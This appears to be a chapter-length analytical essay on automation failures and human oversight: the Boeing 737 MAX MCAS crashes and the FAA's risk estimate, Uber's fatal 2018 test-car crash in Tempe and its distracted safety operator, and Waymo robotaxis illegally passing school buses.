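The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both crash investigations, explains why Boeing added it in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high relative to the airflow. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

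The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS did not compare their readings, so one faulty sensor could activate it. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. After MCAS had acted several times, the captain turned off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew finished the flight adjusting the stabilizer by hand. This near miss showed both the problem and a way to control it. After landing, the captain told an engineer about airspeed and altitude warnings and a pressure light. The NTSB does not list the stabilizer's uncommanded movement among the problems the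 captain reported.

The Ethiopian crew also used the cutout switches, but by then the stabilizer was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Flight recorder data suggest that they turned the stabilizer motor back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

### An unknown system and a silent alert

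Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual and the list of differences that pilots of older 737s had to learn. Dan Carey, president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like earlier 737s so that airlines would spend less on training. At a meeting in November 2018, Boeing officials told the union that a trained pilot was part of the system, in effect the backup if MCAS failed. A union official answered that the Lion Air pilots had not known MCAS was on the aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes both sides. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in a prosecutorial tone, but they drew heavily on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

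The MAX was also supposed to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed. But the display software showed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which airlines had not bought for most of the fleet. Boeing engineers discovered this in 2017, but the company judged that it did not affect safety and left the fix for a later software update. The FAA learned of the defect only after the Lion Air crash.

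The broken alert was itself a latent failure. The screen showed no message whether the sensors agreed or the alert did not work, so pilots had no way to notice the defect. In the reliability formula for idle safeguards, the defect belonged to Q₀, because it was present from delivery and ordinary checks did not detect it. To find it, someone had to deliberately feed the display two different readings. It is less clear how much a working alert would have helped in the air, where the crews already faced several warnings, none of which mentioned MCAS. It would probably have been more useful on the ground after the near miss, because it would have directed mechanics to the sensors.

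### How Boeing rated the fault

Aircraft makers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how much backup the design needs. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's work. A major failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A single device can usually meet that target, whereas the higher classes generally call for duplicate parts. The rating therefore made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor, and it depended on how Boeing expected pilots to react.

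Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would and watching what pilots did. Its engineers did not simulate the failed sensor that would cause the movement. A failed sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with airspeed and altitude alerts. The pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions, and the crews of both accident flights and the near miss had all of them. NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. (People who supervise automation are often slower than its designers expect, as a fatal accident with a test car in 2018 also showed.)

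FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds, but in late 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA. Asked about the test later, Boeing's former chief engineer on the MAX and the FAA's administrator both replied that everyone knew a runaway stabilizer was dangerous if pilots did not intervene, although the test pilot had tried to intervene and had been too slow.

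In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer much farther. Pilots repeated the simulator assessment and kept the rating. But Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures, and its hazard table still listed the old limits. Its engineers had decided that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, perhaps because they expected pilots to deal with the first.

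The FAA was poorly placed to catch any of this. It first reserved the right to review MCAS, then delegated final approval to Boeing. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, FAA certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the Lion Air crash (Insurance Journal, 2020). In December 2018 Boeing presented the gaps in its analysis to the agency and concluded that none had broken a rule. A draft FAA review reached the same conclusion in February 2019. Like Knight's compliance review, both assessments checked whether rules had been followed and could not identify risks the rules didn't cover.

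### The estimate of December 2018

The FAA's standard method for estimating the risk from a known fault is the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. For faults that occur at random, analysts multiply the number of failures they expect by the chance that a failure turns fatal, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). On 3 December 2018, FAA staff applied this method to MCAS, assuming an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to recover. They estimated that without a fix there would be 15.4 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with 2,921 deaths.

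According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA must issue at least an airworthiness directive, a mandatory instruction to operators, for any result above 0.02. The MAX result was 770 times that threshold. But the FAA had already issued a directive on 7 November, telling airlines to remind pilots how to recover from unwanted stabilizer movement. The directive did not mention MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA board that reviewed the estimate decided that the directive and a bulletin from Boeing were sufficient until new software was ready. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, later told House investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

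### The chance of a second crash

Fifteen crashes over the life of a fleet says little about the next few months. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−μ)

where μ is the expected number of crashes in the period. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, so the rate is 15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 30), or about 0.000107 crashes for each aircraft flying for one year. The two crashes were 132 days apart. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft in that time and brought the fleet to 387, so the average was about 313, and together they flew for about 113 aircraft-years. This makes μ about 0.012 and P about 1.2 per cent. Anyone who took the estimate to mean a crash every two years from the start would have got 17 per cent, because that rate applies only to the full fleet of 4,800.

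The result depends almost entirely on the share of crews who fail. If one sensor failure in 100 is fatal, 15.4 crashes imply 1,540 sensor failures over the fleet's life, about 1.2 of them in those 132 days. The table keeps the number of sensor failures fixed and varies the share of crews who fail. Its last column uses a fleet life of 45 years, the figure in Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

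| Share of crews who fail to recover | Expected crashes in 132 days | Chance of at least one (30-year life) | Chance of at least one (45-year life) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.012 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 0.024 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.12 | 11% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 45% | 33% |
| 100% | 1.2 | 70% | 55% |

The second crash was very unlikely if the FAA's figure for crew failures was right, but its probability was close to 50% if half of all crews fail.

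### What one accident can say about the rate

By December 2018, two crews were known to have faced this failure, and one of them had recovered. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee (2020), made this comparison at a hearing and observed that the record fell to one recovery in three after the Ethiopian crash. If the true rate at which crews failed to recover had been 1 per cent, the chance of at least one such outcome in two cases would have been about 2 per cent.

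Two cases are too few to establish that 50 per cent is the right estimate. A statistician who began with no opinion would conclude only that the rate was probably between 9 and 91 per cent. The FAA was also examining MCAS only because an aircraft had crashed, and investigators who look only at faults that have caused deaths will tend to overestimate how often such faults are fatal.

The sensible course is to combine the two cases with whatever reason there was for the 1 per cent estimate. If that reason deserves as much weight as 100 observed cases, one failure in the two added cases raises the estimate to (1 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or about 2 per cent. If it deserves only as much weight as ten cases, the estimate rises to (0.1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 9 per cent.

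Nobody outside the FAA can say exactly how much the MAX figure was worth, because the agency refused to discuss its inputs with the National Academies' committee. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he chose the number in a different assessment. He asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly, got wildly different answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as reasonable. If the MAX figure had a similar origin, valuing it at even ten cases seems generous, and the risk of a second crash within the 132 days was something like one in ten.

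### The case for grounding and the case for waiting

Officials deciding in early December whether to keep the aircraft flying had to consider the risk until the fix arrived. Boeing was aiming for 12 April, while the FAA expected the new software by July. Assuming deliveries continued at the same pace, the chance of another crash by the end of July was about 3 per cent if one crew in 100 failed and about 25 per cent if one in ten did. At the FAA's figure of about 190 deaths per crash, the expected toll was five or six deaths in the first case and about 55 in the second.

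The case for grounding the aircraft did not depend on the higher figure. DeFazio pointed out that the usual standard for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion. That standard applies to each flight hour, so if an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the FAA's own estimate is about 36 in a billion. One bad sensor could cause a crash, the alert for that condition did not work on most of the aircraft, and one of the two crews to encounter the fault had lost control. Passengers could have flown on other airliners, at a cost to the airlines and to Boeing.

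The FAA gave several reasons for waiting. One came from Steve Dickson, who became administrator in August 2019 and told the House committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. This is hard to accept, because Dickson later wrote to DeFazio that the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The agency had also decided to require a design change by the time of the November directive.

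Bahrami argued that designers always rely on pilots to do certain things, and that here the pilots had a procedure. This argument deserves more weight, because the crew of the near miss had saved their aircraft with the cutout switches, and after the reminder in November every crew should have known to do the same. The Lion Air pilots had not had that reminder, so it was reasonable to expect that fewer than one in two crews would fail. But the reminder did not name the system that would push the nose down, and nobody had checked how ordinary crews performed when the stick shaker and the other alerts went off together.

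The promise of a quick repair also made waiting look safer than it was. On 27 November a Boeing official told the pilots' union that the changes might take about six weeks. A six-week wait carried less than half the risk of a wait until mid-April, but the date slipped, and the FAA does not seem to have treated the delay as a reason to reconsider.

Waiting was defensible if the FAA's figure of 1 in 100 was about right, and the FAA could have tested that figure cheaply. It could have put 20 airline crews in a simulator with a failed sensor and every alert it caused. If one crew in ten would fail, the test would have had an 88 per cent chance of showing at least one failure. It could therefore have exposed a serious error within weeks, although confirming the FAA's figure would have taken about 300 crews without a failure. Boeing's test pilot had already given one discouraging result, which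 the FAA apparently did not have.

The FAA also had options short of grounding the whole fleet. It could have required simulator training, issued a directive that explained MCAS, or stopped new deliveries. Stopping deliveries would have held the fleet at about 240 aircraft and reduced exposure between the crashes by nearly a quarter. It would also have kept the aircraft that crashed in Ethiopia, which Boeing delivered in November 2018, out of service.

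After the second crash, the FAA again waited while China, Britain and many other countries grounded the MAX within two days. The agency said it had no data to justify a grounding. According to the inspector general's findings, quoted by AVweb, it received raw flight data on 11 March, but the data were not detailed enough for a comparison with the Lion Air flight, and some early information pointed away from MCAS. An FAA engineer had drafted an analysis that put the risk at 13 times the agency's standard. Airlinerwatch (2023) reports that the draft never went to managers for review, also for lack of detailed data. On 13 March, satellite data and a part from the wreckage showed that the two flights were similar, and the FAA grounded the MAX.

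The risk over those three days was small. Even if half of all crews failed to handle the fault and the whole fleet kept flying, the chance of a third crash was about 2 per cent. But grounding the fleet for three days would also have caused little disruption, and the FAA could have lifted the grounding if the second crash had turned out to have a different cause. The FAA demanded evidence that the aircraft was unsafe, even though two similar crashes of a new model in five months had already removed most of the grounds for presuming it safe.

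### What has changed since

Boeing's new software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits how far MCAS can push the nose down, and the two flight computers now check each other's commands. The FAA recertified the MAX on 18 November 2020 and, as HSToday reports, made the findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them to Boeing. But the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If so, the FAA lacked an independent measurement of pilot reaction time, where independence mattered most.

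In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also ordered the National Academies' review, which found that the FAA had one recognised expert in its risk method and no formal training in it. The review recommended that the agency measure how crews actually perform, state the uncertainty in its results, and submit important assessments to independent review. In 2023 the inspector general reported that the agency still lacked quantified data on pilots' reactions, and asked it to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet. The FAA agreed, and it has drafted a revised handbook for its risk method.

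A more recent case suggests that practice has changed less than the rules. In 2023 bird strikes on two Southwest Airlines 737 MAX flights set off a device that protects the engine from damage, and smoke entered the cabin on one flight and the cockpit on the other. Both landed safely. One FAA team wanted airlines to change their takeoff procedures until a permanent fix was ready, but another team, which had the final say, refused because the change might add to pilots' work and create new hazards. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the inspector general found in 2026 that the FAA had followed its policy, but that its own accident investigators thought the risk assessment relied too much on human judgement, and that training simulators did not reproduce the smoke. Airlines should have the new software installed by mid-2028, more than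 four years after the second incident. In January 2026 American carriers were still flying hundreds of affected aircraft without the fix, but the inspector general knew of no further cases up to then, so the FAA may have judged this risk correctly.

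## The human supervisor in Uber's 2018 test-car crash

Uber relied on a human backup when it tested self-driving cars on public roads, much as Boeing relied on pilots to step in if MCAS failed. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The operator had been looking down and braked only after the impact.

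### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash using the car's detailed records.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification and predicted path | Action by the car or operator |
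|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, standing still, then moving along the next lane | No response |
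| 1.5 | Unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Software registers an emergency and holds back braking |
| 1 | No change | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | No change | Alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane. Whenever Herzberg's classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. As a result, for more than four seconds it treated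 her as either stationary or on a course alongside the car, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it gave the operator no signal that this second had begun. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

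Removing the one-second wait would not have prevented the collision. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The software could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so even if it had started braking at once, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

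Slowing slightly several seconds earlier could have given Herzberg time to get clear. Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet, which takes about half a second at four feet a second. The car would have arrived about half a second later if it had travelled at 40 mph instead of 44 after the radar detected her.

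### Decisions made before the drive

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber had them switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brake unit could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, and its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a track, the Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed sharply. By December 2018 Uber and Volvo had solved the technical conflict, and the two systems ran together.

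Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make recording easier. This let Uber run more cars. General Motors' affiliate Cruise used two people, according to Fortune (2019). If two people each look away a third of the time, independently, both are looking away only about a ninth of the time. The gain at Uber would have been smaller because the second person also had to use a laptop, but that person would probably also have objected if the supervisor had watched a television show.

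Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the video. Supervisors usually checked it after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss violators, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. These cases were a warning sign, and regular checks would have been easy. The operator in Tempe spent 34 per cent of her driving time looking down on the night of the crash. If her earlier trips were similar, ten still frames chosen at random from one of them would have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one that showed her looking down. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her video. She had driven the route 73 times and had received an award for her performance.

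Another warning came five days before the crash, when Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed Uber executives. According to Corbett (2018), *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, he wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that several operators did not seem properly vetted or trained. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting a second person back in each car. Uber's records, as NTSB investigators summarised them, look less alarming. They list 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. But that count covers only cars in self-driving mode, and Miller may have included damage from manual driving.

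Arizona's rules added little protection. An order of 1 March 2018 required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars could reach a safe condition after a failure. Companies that tested with a person in the car did not have to submit anything. The state in effect accepted the operator's presence as a safeguard without asking whether it worked.

These decisions can be judged too harshly in hindsight. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that people who know how an accident ended exaggerate what others should have foreseen, and judge decisions by their results. The one-second wait had a sensible purpose, and NTSB investigators accepted that such a delay may be technically reasonable. The failure to plan for jaywalkers is harder to excuse, because Uber used motorised dummies to train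 its operators to watch for them. Operators also met jaywalkers routinely on the road, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### What the supervisor needed

A human supervisor is a useful safeguard only if they can see and understand the failure, have the time and authority to act, and stay attentive even though failures are rare.

Herzberg was visible before the crash. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards the site and saw a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet. The officer knew where to look, but streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view in the last 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator could not see the software failing, because no display showed that it kept reclassifying Herzberg or that it was holding back the brakes.

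Any driver knows what to do about a person in the road, but a test operator also has to guess whether the car will respond, which makes the situation harder to understand. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so a conscientious operator might have waited to see what the car would do.

NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The lower figure counts from the end of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a curve seldom look beyond their own lane. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, which left a little under two seconds to react. That is enough for a driver who brakes on seeing a pedestrian, but not much for one who first waits to see whether the software will respond. Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help.

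The operator had full authority over the car and could have disengaged the software by touching the brake or turning the wheel, but she had no authority over the test programme. Macrae cites press reports that Uber staff with safety concerns could not ground the fleet, although staff at other developers commonly could.

Supervision depends on attention, and the operator's attention plainly failed. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The last glance began just before the radar detected Herzberg and lasted about five seconds.

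### Why watching is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. They also ask operators to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than operators can. Skills fade without practice, yet operators need them most when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms are therefore needed to detect these events, and someone still has to notice if an alarm stops working.

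The Tempe crash happened 39 minutes after the car reached public roads, but tiredness from monitoring the car cannot fully explain it. The operator's phone was already streaming a show when the drive began. About 15 minutes into the drive, on the street where the crash later happened, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

NTSB investigators called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system too little, often because it seldom fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated the effect in a 1993 experiment. Volunteers carried out two flight tasks by hand while an automated system checked for engine faults, and they had to catch the faults it missed. They caught about 33 per cent when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it kept changing. This difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task,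 which counts against Uber's decision to give one person both jobs.

The 18 known phone violations, found with very little checking, suggest that a company should expect some of its staff to watch television at the wheel. Most Uber operators may never have done so, and complacency does not excuse any who did.

People also miss AI errors when they have minutes rather than seconds to look for them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with optional diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to judge AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the rest. The trial was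 small and involved no real patients, but it suggests that training alone is not enough to prevent such mistakes.

The effort of intervening also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

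### Who took the blame

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (WAMC, 2019). The prosecutor came from neighbouring Yavapai County because the local office had a potential conflict of interest. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence replied that Uber had made an eventual crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee.

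The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. NTSB investigators concluded that her own phone had distracted her, but the camera did not show that phone while she was driving. She had told the investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradicted this. If she was reading work messages, Uber's working practices may have contributed to the distraction.

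In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators in such cases to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. When an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

The criminal outcome in Tempe fits Elish's argument, since the operator was convicted and the company that designed her job was not charged. But Vasquez had more control than the people Elish mainly has in mind. She could have stopped the car, and she was breaking a rule she had been taught. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Criminal law punishes people who break a duty, and Uber's decision to remove the second operator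 involved no obvious crime. Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely, as they have begun to do in crashes involving driver-assistance systems.

### Designing oversight that works

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may trust it too much, override it, and stop it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

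Cars come under separate EU rules, so Article 14 would not directly govern a case like Tempe. Uber would still have met several of its requirements on paper, because the car had a knob for switching the software off and its operators had three weeks of training that covered the system's limits. The hidden one-second wait would have been hard to reconcile with the requirement that people be able to detect anomalies. But Article 14 is mostly about what overseers must be *able* to do, and Vasquez was able to stop the car.

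In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues propose a stricter test, whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. They say an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. Otherwise the organisation has only an illusion of control, and the overseer is responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They also distinguish three layers of oversight: real-time oversight, which catches single errors; systemic oversight, in which people study many cases and change the design; and a third layer, which enforces laws and contracts.

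Uber relied heavily on the real-time layer. Its operators repeatedly encountered jaywalkers, and someone who reviewed those encounters together could have asked why the software had no way to account for them. Such a review would have helped whether or not the operator was watching the road on 18 March. The framework came out of a research seminar, and its authors have not yet shown that organisations following it have fewer accidents.

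Macrae reaches a similar conclusion from 48 public documents about the crash. Uber's testing produced surprises faster than its staff could study them. Managers reportedly took days to review an incident in which a test car drove on the pavement. Macrae therefore argues that a company should run no more tests than it can learn from. Miller had likewise told executives in his email not to drive the cars more than necessary. Macrae also finds cultural causes, including pressure to log miles and to launch a taxi service by the end of 2018, but much of the evidence for them comes from press interviews. He calls his framework provisional. It rests on one crash, so Perrow's point about similar organisations that had no accident applies to it too.

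Defenders of human oversight can reply that the oversight in Tempe was bad, and that better oversight could help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to beat both. That is encouraging for test cars with immature software, but less so for systems that usually outperform their supervisors.

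Uber's changes after the crash show what better design might involve. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Any employee could ask for testing to stop. Uber also removed the one-second wait and programmed the software to account for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

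The simplest change was to lower the top speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, the operator would have had more than six seconds over the same stretch of road instead of 3.9, and the car would have needed about 1.2 seconds to stop. Uber made all these changes together and at first tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so no one could tell from its later record how much the better supervision contributed.

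## Waymo's robotaxis and school buses: rare failures across a fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, unlike Uber's car in Tempe. In autumn 2025 its fleet drove about two million miles a week. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them while children were getting on or off. No Waymo car is known to have hit a child at a bus, so these were near misses.

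### From Atlanta to Austin

The first case to become public happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a bus. On 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), listed one report from the media and none from the manufacturer. Because the fleet covered so many miles, NHTSA thought it had very likely done the same thing before.

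The Atlanta case led Austin's school district to check footage from its own buses. Bus drivers had reported nothing, an assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the video showed repeated violations. On 20 November, the district's lawyers told Waymo in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), that they had found 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. The letter describes a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

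Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it filed when it recalled the software in December. Its cars had long included a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The updated software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before the release, so the fault came from combining it with the new prediction method, as Perrow's theory would lead one to expect.

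Waymo's own monitoring picked up a case on 22 September, and in October its engineers found the cause while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Finding the problem took a few weeks from the mid-September rollout, and the repair was finished 18 days after approval. That is fast compared with the 737 MAX, although the cars kept driving throughout.

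Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. School districts counted more cases, with 19 in Austin starting in August and six in Atlanta's public schools, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If any of the Austin cases came before mid-September, when most of the fleet received the August software, that software may not explain every case.

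### One program in three thousand cars

Every Waymo car ran a copy of the same program, so Waymo estimated on the recall form that 100 per cent of the affected vehicles had the defect. A mechanical fault, such as a cracked brake hose, can occur in one car and not another.

For the same reason, Waymo could repair the whole fleet in 12 days without bringing any car into a garage. But the August release had reached the cars the same way, and it gave all of them a fault that none had shown before.

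An operator can reduce this danger by sending a release to a few cars first, which works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly 15 million miles, a rate of one per 1.2 million miles. A trial on 5 per cent of the fleet would have covered 100,000 miles a week and taken about 12 weeks to produce one citation. Unticketed violations would have shortened the wait if someone had been looking for them.

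### After the repair

On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. It began installing them that day, so some of the five violations the district counted after the letter may have involved cars without the update. Later violations are harder to explain this way. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars, and two or three more violations followed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the Austin total at 24 by mid-January 2026.

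The Austin count up to January gives little evidence that the repair helped. It rose by five cases in eight weeks, but about three of those weeks were holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 cases a week, five school weeks would have produced 7.5 cases on average, and would have produced five or fewer about one time in four.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software had acted cautiously and the human safeguard failed, so repairing the August fault could not have prevented the incident.

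The NTSB later added a violation on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, so it may not appear until 2027 or later.

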